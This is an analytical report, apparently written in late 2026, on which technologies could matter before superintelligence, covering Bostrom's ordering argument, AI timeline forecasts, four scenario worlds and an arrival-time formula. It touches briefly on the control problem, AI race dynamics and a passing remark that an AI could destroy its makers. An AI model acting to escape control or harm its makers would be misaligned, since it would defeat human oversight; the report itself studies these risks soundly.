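# Which technologies could matter most before superintelligence, and in which circumstances

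## What the question asks and why the order of inventions matters

A pre-superintelligence technology is one that could be in use, with large effects, before superintelligence exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. It remains hypothetical, and informed people put it anywhere from a few years to many decades away. In the meantime, other inventions may shift power between states and companies, speed up AI research, or change how well people understand what is coming. Some will not matter, because they arrive too late or because superintelligence makes them obsolete within months. A funder or official choosing between these inventions therefore needs a view on the order in which they will arrive.

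Little research addresses that ordering directly. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that knowing which changes come early would guide action at least as much as knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Much of the discussion starts from an older argument in chapter 14 of philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

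### The terms

A superintelligence would outdo the best human experts in nearly every field, including mathematics, military strategy and drug design. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Nobody has set an exact threshold. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in November 2026 that superintelligence was approaching. According to Raj, this came just after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes a smaller result, an improved bound on a related quantity, and treats the hypothesis as unsolved. Even a confirmed proof would not be enough to show superintelligence, because it would demonstrate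 extraordinary ability in only one field.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. For example, the same system could competently do a company's bookkeeping and draft its patent applications.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. In a toy model from Bostrom's book, the rate of improvement equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of improving further. Suppose that human researchers double a system's ability every 18 months, and that the system eventually contributes as much to the research as all the humans together. If the difficulty keeps falling as it did before, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Much of this speedup comes from the falling difficulty,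 and Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. According to Outlook India, no AI has yet developed its own successor without people.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had such an advantage then, or been in a position to get one, but it did not use its monopoly to impose its will on all others.

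The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, and a technology can shift it either way. Small armed drones favour the attacker when a drone costs far less than both the vehicle it destroys and the missile needed to stop it.

Lock-in is an outcome that becomes very hard to reverse. For example, five states gained vetoes in the United Nations Security Council in 1945. Any change to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five, so their vetoes have outlasted the balance of power that produced them.

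### What counts as an early technology

Three cases need separating, because different things set their dates.

Narrow AI tools do one job or a family of related jobs, such as finding flaws in software or forecasting elections. They depend on little besides progress in AI, and they can spread quickly once they work. Forethought estimates that about a billion people use chatbots at least weekly, some three years after ChatGPT launched, and adds that a tool can matter without having many users. A few journalists or advisers who consult an automated forecaster can pass its results on to everyone else, much as weather services pass on satellite data.

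AI may also help to invent things other than AI, such as a drug, an enzyme or a better battery. It shortens the design work, but laboratory tests, factories and regulators still take time, and this remaining delay can be longer than the time AI saved.

Some technologies don't need AI. Genetic selection of embryos, for example, relies on DNA sequencing and fertility medicine, and the resulting children take about twenty years to grow up regardless of progress in computing. If AI advances quickly, a technology like this can work as intended and still come too late to matter before superintelligence.

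The boundaries between categories are blurry. A drone needs AI for autonomous targeting but not when a human pilots it. AGI counts as a pre-superintelligence technology if it arrives months or years before superintelligence.

### Bostrom's argument about order

Scientists often object that steering technology is futile, since somebody will build whatever is feasible. Bostrom grants them the premise for the sake of argument, under the name of the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Futility does not follow, he replies. It still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. (His policy conclusion, that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, goes by the name of differential technology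 development, a term that Michael Nielsen (2024) traces to a Bostrom paper of 2002.)

Bostrom then adopts what he calls the impersonal standpoint, which gives future people the same weight as those alive now. The outcomes to fear most from this standpoint are existential catastrophes, which end humanity or ruin its prospects for good. A well-built superintelligence would remove many of their causes. It could find countermeasures to asteroids and natural pandemics, and it would handle dangerous technologies with fewer mistakes than people do. If its arrival produced a single decision-maker for the whole world, wars and arms races would end too. Advanced nanotechnology, Bostrom's main comparison, would not remove the risks of superintelligence, so a world that survived nanotechnology would still have to face them.

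There is a case for hurrying superintelligence even if it is the most dangerous technology. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology causes a catastrophe if it comes first, and *s* the chance that superintelligence does. If superintelligence comes first and then keeps nanotechnology safe, humanity survives with probability 1 − *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*), which is always smaller. With invented values of 10% for *n* and 20% for *s*, the chances of survival are 80% and 72%.

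This holds only if *s* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives, and Bostrom thinks it would fall over the decades. His main reason is that a later arrival would give researchers longer to work on the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. They had only recently begun when he wrote. He also hopes, with less confidence, that international cooperation and general good sense will improve over time. In the invented example, the delay lowers the overall risk if it reduces the danger of superintelligence from 20% to below about 11%. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the algebra can show what people disagree about but cannot settle the disagreement.

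Bostrom leans towards superintelligence arriving later, based on a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, as with the yearly chance of nuclear war. A step risk belongs to a single transition, and hurrying doesn't necessarily reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He saw superintelligence mainly as a step risk and thought the present level of state risk was low, so waiting ten years would add little risk and might allow a good deal of preparation.

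*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises Kenzi Amodei's objection to that last estimate. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If the hard step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight than Bostrom gives them. But the hard step may just as well lie in the past, such as in the origin of life, and commenters on the post noted that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading through space. The argument also doesn't single out any particular technology, so it is of limited use for choosing among them.

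Nanotechnology is the easy comparison because it only adds danger. Other inventions could lower *s*. Bostrom's example is cognitive enhancement, which means anything that makes people think better, alone or in groups. It would speed up AI along with everything else, leaving fewer years to work on the control problem. He still tentatively favours it, because the control problem calls for foresight and theoretical insight more than accumulated experience, so smarter people would make up for the lost years and perhaps more. If he is right, some technologies are worth having before superintelligence even if they make it arrive sooner. He sees lie detection and surveillance as mixed, because they could make treaties easier to verify but could also keep a tyranny in power permanently.

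Twelve years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only the interests of people alive today, of whom 170,000 die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, then launching it at once beats never launching it whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year assumption. If success added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%. When delay is an option and safety research makes progress, most versions of his model recommend waiting several years at most. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means reaching AGI quickly, then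 pausing briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The two standpoints give different dates but involve the same kind of trade-off. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, the best time for superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. If another year of work would raise the chance of a safe transition by 2%, and the chance of some other catastrophe during that year is 0.5%, waiting is worthwhile. New weapons raise the background hazard, which is a reason to hurry. Tools that help safety researchers raise the value of each extra year. From the 2026 standpoint, medicine that slowed ageing without superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful.

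### Technology couplings

People cannot always choose inventions one at a time. Bostrom calls it a technology coupling when developing one technology has a robust tendency to lead to another. The second may be a precursor that the first requires, or an application so obvious that somebody is bound to build it. A funder who accelerates a desirable technology is therefore also responsible for any undesirable one coupled to it.

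His main example is brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software. Research on it might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without reproducing anyone's mind, and which he considers the least safe kind of AI. Suppose that emulation is the best outcome, AI designed from scratch the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst. Pursuing emulation could then lead to neuromorphic AI, when pursuing AI designed from scratch would have achieved the second-best outcome.

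Most candidate technologies today are coupled to AI progress itself. A forecasting assistant built on a large language model improves when the language model improves, but the same improvement brings automated AI research nearer. Anyone who wants good forecasting tools early and superintelligence late would do better to fund what only forecasting needs, such as question sets and records of past accuracy, than better language models in general. Computer chips pose the same problem more directly. Faster chips bring AI sooner, let developers substitute brute force for understanding, and leave more spare computing power for an intelligence explosion to use. Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable, and also that nobody had much influence over it.

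### Why an early technology can outlast its usefulness

Drones, vaccines and forecasting tools made before superintelligence can matter a great deal if they affect who builds it, under what rules, or with what understanding of the danger. This is true even though a superintelligence could presumably design better versions.

Small leads may be enough to decide the first of these. Bostrom compared when the leading power and its nearest rival acquired six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The gap was 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, 49 for the fission bomb and 36 for the fusion bomb, but only four for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, and one for putting a person in space. Espionage helped many of the followers. He then imagines two AI projects six months apart, each of which needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does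 most of the research, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the point of rapid growth. In such a race, a tool that saves half a year of research could decide who wins, and so could a cyberattack that copies the leader's work.

Rules depend on what the parties can check and how far they trust one another. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed its nuclear monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union would have been outvoted in the agency. Forty years later Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with Moscow, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. Better verification would not have resolved Stalin's objection, though it might have helped with Gorbachev's. A technology that let rival governments inspect each other's AI projects could make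 agreements possible that today would rest on trust alone.

The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to get leaders to understand a new technology's importance. It began only after Leó Szilárd had persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even then. Tools that made good foresight easier to obtain might help the next warning reach leaders more directly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends building and testing AI tools for collective decisions now, so that they are widely used by the time an intelligence explosion is underway.

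Not every early technology is important, however. Forethought concedes that small changes will tend to come before big ones. A safe superintelligence could also take over many problems that people would otherwise have to solve in advance, but it could not change who built it.

How much early technologies could matter depends on how AI develops, so this report first describes the possible worlds, drawing on trajectories that Forethought has sketched and a list of candidate technologies that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo drew up in 2020. It then gives a test for whether a technology would matter and covers nine groups of candidates, starting with automated research because that determines when the rest arrive. It next considers whether anyone can change the order of arrival, and ends with a ranking for each world.

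## Choosing the worlds to judge against

A technology that matters a great deal if superintelligence is fifteen years away may be worthless if superintelligence is one year away. Anyone comparing technologies therefore needs scenarios to judge them against. There are at least two ways to choose these scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, listed separate changes that might happen before AGI and drew combinations of them at random. Forethought sketched three complete trajectories and asked what each would mean for people trying to help.

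### Drawing futures at random

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) wrote that people tend to imagine AGI appearing in a world much like the present, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. When a commenter doubted that almost everyone agrees, Kokotajlo conceded that he had generalised from the people he had talked to. He collected possible changes by brainstorming, asking others, searching the web and reading existing lists, such as Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He kept those that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. He included entries when in doubt and spent little time on each.

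The result has 47 entries in six loose categories: inputs to AI, technical tools, human effectiveness, attitudes toward AGI, precursors to AGI, and shifts in the balance of power. Many are events rather than technologies, including a large war and the formation of a world government. Each entry is labeled by what it might affect: how long advanced AI takes to arrive, how hard it is technically to make it safe, how easily the relevant actors can coordinate on policy, how chaotic the world is, or something else. Prediction tools have all five labels, while theorem provers have only the technical safety label, because they might help with research that relies on proofs.

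Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal also built a "Generate Future" button. The user gives each entry a probability of happening, in a strategically relevant way, before advanced AI arrives, and the button draws a future from those numbers. It can expose bad estimates. Kokotajlo once found his random futures too crazy and concluded that his probabilities were too high. (The page offers preset values, but he spent a few seconds on each and asks readers not to take them seriously.)

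The main flaw, which Kokotajlo points out himself, is that the button ignores correlations. It can draw both a boom and a stagnation in computing hardware, and the user has to notice and flip a coin to choose between them. Independent draws can also make a quiet run-up to AGI, in which none of the 47 entries happens, look almost impossible when it isn't. Suppose that each entry has a 10% chance. If the entries are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9⁴⁷, or about 0.7%. If a single common cause brings either all of them or none, that chance is 90%.

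His alternative procedure mostly avoids this problem by moving five years at a time:

1. Give each entry a probability of happening in the next five years.
2. Press the button and record what happens.
3. Revise the probabilities for the following five years in light of those results.
4. Repeat, using random numbers to decide whether AGI arrives in each year.

Kokotajlo thinks this is less biased than the usual way of writing scenarios, in which the author picks an interesting feature of the future and then invents a past to justify it.

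He tried the procedure in 2020 and wrote a short story based on the results. The draw for 2020–2025 produced six entries, including cheaper computing, prediction tools, better counterespionage and the automation of labour. In the story, cheap computing makes AI prediction tools possible, and these tools also learn to spot intruders in computer networks. Self-driving cars put about ten million Americans out of work by 2025 in the story, but this did not happen in reality. He then rolled 2029 as the year AGI arrives. In the second period, the prediction tools develop into research tools, which design better hardware, which runs better research tools, until people are needed only as overseers. One company reaches superhuman AGI four months before its rival. The story ends in 2030 with the struggle for control unresolved.

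Kokotajlo already knew that AGI was due in 2029 when he revised the probabilities for the second period, so he again fitted part of the story to a known ending. The story is still useful for showing how one invention can lead to another. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later wrote a much more detailed scenario for *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, then scrapped it and started over. Neither method gives a manageable set of worlds, because the 47 entries alone allow about 140 trillion combinations and a story follows only one of them.

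### Three trajectories and what they call for

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), another version of its essay on ordering, begins with the broad course of events instead.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives while governments and other institutions are much as they are now. The priority is to prepare for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems can wait until superintelligence exists.

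In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on longer and longer tasks and drive growth in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people, and society learns by trial and error how to handle AI agents. There are more billionaires, and many people lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion comes later. Forethought infers that plans that need serious political will may become more realistic, and that somebody should prepare for governments that cannot keep up with private groups or no longer act in their citizens' interests. Knowing how to put huge amounts of automated labour to good use would also be especially valuable.

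On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background much as a search engine does. Forethought thinks these changes are important to understand and shape, and that a focus on AGI can too easily obscure them. People who use the right systems understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale deliberation may become feasible. It would then make sense to prepare for ambitious agreements about AI and to rely less on current ways of making decisions. The same systems could also mislead millions of people at once, so people would also need ways to measure which ones deserve trust.

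Forethought thinks that someone who believes only AGI matters is betting on something close to the silent explosion. The bet could be justified because progress to AGI may be too fast for other technologies to develop and spread, or because work may have the most impact in that world, where few others would be working on the problem and the stakes would be extreme. Forethought rejects both arguments, without calling the bet clearly wrong. Against the first, it argues that today's systems already seem close to causing large changes, that technology rarely advances in big jumps, and that adoption can be quick, as it was with smartphones and navigation apps. Against the second, it finds the actions people propose for a silent explosion underwhelming, which it admits is a subjective judgement.

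The best reply is that a sudden world only needs AI research to speed up faster than everyone else can put AI to use, which doesn't take a big jump. Evidence for this grew in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found a marked acceleration inside one leading company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *the future will be weirder than that* goes further and allows for only two futures: AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It criticises animal advocates who plan for a world with transformative AI in which factory farms still exist.

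That essay is persuasive about the period after AGI, but much less so about the period before it. AI can change how people get their information, or how armies fight, while factory farms carry on as before. The reply about speed is stronger. It makes the sudden world harder to dismiss than it was when Forethought wrote, but it does not justify planning for that world alone. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, takes the recent evidence very seriously and rejects both plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

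### The four worlds

| World | What happens before superintelligence | Time for other inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Little changes until an intelligence explosion brings superintelligence quickly | Months, so mainly those already in use or nearly ready |
| Broad-acceleration | AI speeds up the economy and many sciences for years | Several years, with AI's help |
| Reasoning-tools-first | AI changes how people learn, decide and coordinate before it does much else | Uncertain, and may depend on what people do with the tools |
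| Long-delay | Technical limits or a deliberate slowdown keep superintelligence a decade or more away | A decade or more |

The sudden, broad-acceleration and reasoning-tools-first worlds are Forethought's trajectories with some changes. The sudden world does not require a single breakthrough. Broad acceleration has to last for years, because a few months of fast growth would not give factories and regulators time to respond. In the reasoning-tools-first world, the tools may be good or bad.

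This report adds the long-delay world, which does not come from Forethought. Without it, slow technologies such as embryo selection would fail in every world because none would allow them enough time. A long delay also has serious advocates. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the plan would use global regulation to postpone superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and give outside scientists and inspectors access to data centres. Unlike a delay caused by technical limits, this kind requires ways to check that everyone complies.

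These worlds can also follow one another. Reasoning tools might arrive first and lead governments to agree on a long delay, or a delay might break down and be followed by a sudden intelligence explosion.

### The access gap

The access gap is how far the best-placed actor's version of a technology is ahead of everyone else's, in time or quality. It can be wide or narrow in any of the four worlds, and it can reverse a technology's effect. Kokotajlo gives the example of tools that help groups coordinate, which may give a few groups outsized influence if only they have them, but may reduce conflict and improve judgement generally if most groups do.

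On public measures, Chinese AI models in general were less than a year behind the leading American ones in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Chinese developers let anyone download and run many of their strongest models, so the figure is also a rough guide to how far open models lag.

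The seven-month figure probably understates the gap that matters most, which is between a rival's public release and what the leader is already using in private. Anthropic, for example, began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The same gap in months also matters more when progress is faster. At the August rate of 15 index points a year, seven months amounts to about 9 points. If the leader moved twice as fast, it would amount to about 18. Theft could narrow the gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

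### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasters predict the dates of different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most explicit forecasts, uses several. The table gives its definition of each milestone and the forecasts its members made during 2026.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | April: median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). August: 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) |
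| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | August: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo). November: likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November: 35–65% before 2028 |

The last of these is stronger than AGI but need not be superintelligence.

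AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecasts for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than the forecasters expected. The August update changed the dates little but added new methods. The simplest extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Nobody can measure the doubling time well, and using 3.5 months instead, which the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, moves the date to late 2027.

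The November revision was larger, moving Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest reason. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, an AI-driven speedup as large as the one they inferred from the report had less than a 4% chance. They may well be right to revise, but forecasts that can shift by three years in three months should have wide error bars.

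Others moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. These forecasts are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people, several of them reacting to the same report, whose premises remain hotly contested. At the slow end, Halstead's August figures leave a 20% chance that even an Automated Coder will not exist by 2035.

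### Why the worlds have no probabilities

These numbers are not odds for the four worlds. A forecast of 50% for expert-level AI before 2028 doesn't show how much the economy or public debate will have changed by then. To get the probability of a sudden world, one would have to multiply that 50% by the chance that little else changes first, and then by the chance that superintelligence follows quickly, neither of which the forecasts provide.

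The forecasts also leave out half of the long-delay world, the half in which people deliberately slow AI down. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that nobody does this, and it admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear on the point. A pause or a treaty could therefore postpone every date in the table without proving any of the forecasts wrong.

Which world we end up in also depends partly on which of these technologies comes first. If AI that automates AI research comes first, a sudden world becomes more likely. If good forecasting tools come first, governments might become convinced of the danger early enough to agree on a delay, although Kokotajlo notes that the tools could also speed up AI by showing investors that AGI is within reach. Each technology should therefore be judged both by how much it would matter within a given world and by whether its early arrival would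 make that world more or less likely.

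## A test for whether a technology would matter

The four worlds differ mainly in how much time they leave, but a technology that arrives in time may still change nothing important. Four questions, asked in this order, help to sort the candidates:

1. Does it arrive in time?
2. Through which channel does it act: who holds power, how fast AI comes, how safe AI is, how well people coordinate, or whether civilisation survives?
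3. Does the effect outlast the arrival of superintelligence?
4. Do countermeasures or wide access cancel it?

A technology that clearly fails any one of them can usually be dropped. Timing comes first because judging it requires the least guesswork about politics.

Three of the five channels (AI's speed, AI's safety and coordination) match labels that Kokotajlo gave the entries in his list. A good answer to the channel question identifies who would act differently and how. A cure for baldness might sell to hundreds of millions of people without acting through any of the channels. Other technologies, such as surveillance, act through several channels in opposite directions.

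A technology can pass the third question even if a superintelligence makes it obsolete on the superintelligence's first day, because whoever had used the technology to seize the data centres might still hold them. A slightly better battery would not pass unless someone had already used it to gain something that lasts.

The answer to the fourth question depends on whether a technology's effect comes from being ahead of others. If every government has the same forecasting tool, none gains an edge, but all of them may make fewer mistakes. A biological weapon also stops giving any government an edge once they all have it, and the danger grows.

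### Working out when it arrives

A rough estimate of the arrival date needs four numbers:

T = R(s/k + 1 − s) + D

T is the number of years until the technology is in use. R is the years of research left at today's pace, s is the share of that research that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that share. D is the deployment delay, which includes building factories, getting permits and training people. The share that AI speeds up takes Rs/k years, and the rest takes R(1 − s) years.

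With R = 10, s = 0.6, k = 10 and D = 2, the research takes 4.6 years and T is 6.6 years, compared with 12 years without AI. Even with unlimited k, T would be 6 years, because AI doesn't speed up four years of the research or the two years of deployment. (Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.) Doubling k from 10 to 20 shortens T by less than four months, whereas raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 shortens it by almost two years. The date therefore depends more on how much of the work has to wait for physical processes, such as cells growing or concrete setting, than on how capable the AI is.

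The formula assumes that the speed-up starts today. If it starts in three years, and researchers get through three years of the work in the meantime, the remaining seven years of work take 3.2 years and the total is 8.2. If AI only doubled the pace, which was Kokotajlo's guess for coding in August, T would be 9 years.

A technology that takes 6.6 years would arrive too late in the sudden world, might arrive in time in the broad-acceleration world, and would arrive years early in the long-delay world. It also needs to be in use long enough to have an effect, so arriving a month before superintelligence may be no better than never arriving. The inputs are guesses, so it is better to try a range of values. For example, if R is between 5 and 15, T is between 4.3 and 8.9 years.

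R is especially hard to estimate, even for a technology that already exists elsewhere. The historian Michael Gordin describes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* how badly American officials predicted when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, even though they knew exactly how to make one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and more likely 20. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date. The Soviets first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

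Groves knew that an organisation he controlled held 97% of the world's known uranium, and he was right that materials and heavy industry would hold the Soviets back most. But he did not allow for how much Stalin would sacrifice to get a bomb, or for what Soviet spies had learned. So R depends on how badly somebody wants the technology. Forethought includes investment and deliberate effort among the factors that determine which changes come first.

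Gordin also faults the forecasters for not specifying what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a sizable stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 could go on saying it in 1949. Forecasts for the technologies considered here have the same problem unless they name a milestone, preferably the one at which the technology would begin to have the effect in question.

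### Combining the answers across worlds

Technologies can be compared by multiplying three numbers for each world and adding up the results. The numbers are the probability of that world, the chance that the technology arrives in time there, and the size of its effect there. The effect should already reflect the last three questions, so it is zero if there is no channel, if nothing lasts or if rivals can cancel it.

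Suppose technology A has a 0.9 probability of arriving in time in every world and an effect of 2, in arbitrary units, so it scores 1.8. Technology B has an effect of 10 but can arrive in time only in the long-delay world, where it does so with probability 0.5. B scores 1.0, less than A, if the long-delay world has a probability of 0.2, but 2.0, more than A, if that probability is 0.4. These numbers are made up for illustration.

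The two technologies score the same when the long-delay world has a probability of 36%. This break-even point is often more useful than the scores, because nobody has reliable probabilities for the worlds. Someone who gives a long delay a 5% chance and someone who gives it a 25% chance can both prefer A.

On a single score, a technology that might do great good or equally great harm could get zero, the same as one that does nothing, although the first deserves far more attention. The good and bad effects therefore need separate entries. The sum also treats the probabilities of the worlds as fixed, so it leaves out any value a technology has from making a better world more likely.

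### What the nuclear monopoly could and could not do

The American nuclear monopoly is a useful check on the common claim that a new technology would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, since few technologies have looked more decisive. The details make it doubtful that the United States was in a position to impose its will on everyone else, at least for most of the period, although Bostrom thought it may have been.

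The American arsenal was tiny at first, with 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Crews typically missed by about 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

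Meanwhile the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and Western forces in Europe could field about ten. American planners expected to lose most of the continent at the start of a war, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and then raise an army to fight their way back.

In a secret American military report from May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues examined whether the bombing would be decisive. They estimated that attacking 70 target areas over about 30 days would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people. They concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would probably make most of its people more willing to fight. It also would not seriously impair the army's initial advance into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken Soviet forces later. These estimates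 were optimistic, since they assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target area with a typical miss of only 3,000 feet. Harmon and his colleagues still wanted the bombs used early, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from consolidating its hold on Eastern Europe, building its own bomb or cutting the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. During the blockade, Stalin left the air corridors open, although his forces could have jammed the radars the airlift relied on, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air traffic. He ended the blockade in 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state. In effect, he countered the monopoly without new technology, by keeping the dispute too small to justify a nuclear attack.

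The evidence for that reading is mostly indirect. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin, and Stalin had other reasons for caution. It quotes the historian David Holloway, who concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. If he is right, the bomb was more useful for preventing a war than for extracting concessions.

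An advantage in AI might not have the same limits, because copying software is much faster than making bombs. Anyone who claims it would be decisive should still explain how and in what quantity the owner would use the AI, and what rivals could do in the meantime. Whether nuclear deterrence itself would survive advanced AI is a separate question.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A weapon can make rivals more cautious even when few copies exist, but economic power seems to depend more on how widely a technology is used. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake one another by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, more than by inventing them. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable.

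Ding argues that spreading these technologies depends most on having many engineers of ordinary competence. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to Chang Che's *New Yorker* article on Ding's book. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, yet computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding thinks the United States is also well placed to spread AI, and that its leaders worry too much about keeping inventions from China.

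His claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he was asking how new technology helped Britain become the most productive economy, if technology drove its rise. He said he was not offering a complete explanation of that rise.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews that raise several objections to Ding's theory, with a reply by Ding. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, because it had far fewer people and, more importantly, a complacent political culture that put off economic reforms. On population, Ding replies that Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output 71%, so the challenge was real. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is useful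 only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess, for example by counting how many fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary.

Drezner's other complaint, that the benefits of a general-purpose technology can take decades to appear, matters more here. That is longer than most politicians plan ahead, and it may be longer than the time left before superintelligence. If D is 20 years, T is more than 20 years however much AI speeds up the research, and the benefits come too late in every scenario except perhaps one with a very long delay. Ding's thesis is therefore a good guide to slow competition between economies but not to a race that lasts three years.

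AI could be an exception to the historical pattern. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether it might spread unusually fast because it replaces workers and can copy itself. Ding does not address this question in the reply. If AI does spread this way, the supply of engineers would matter less than it did for electricity, and the supply of computing power might matter more.

### Common errors

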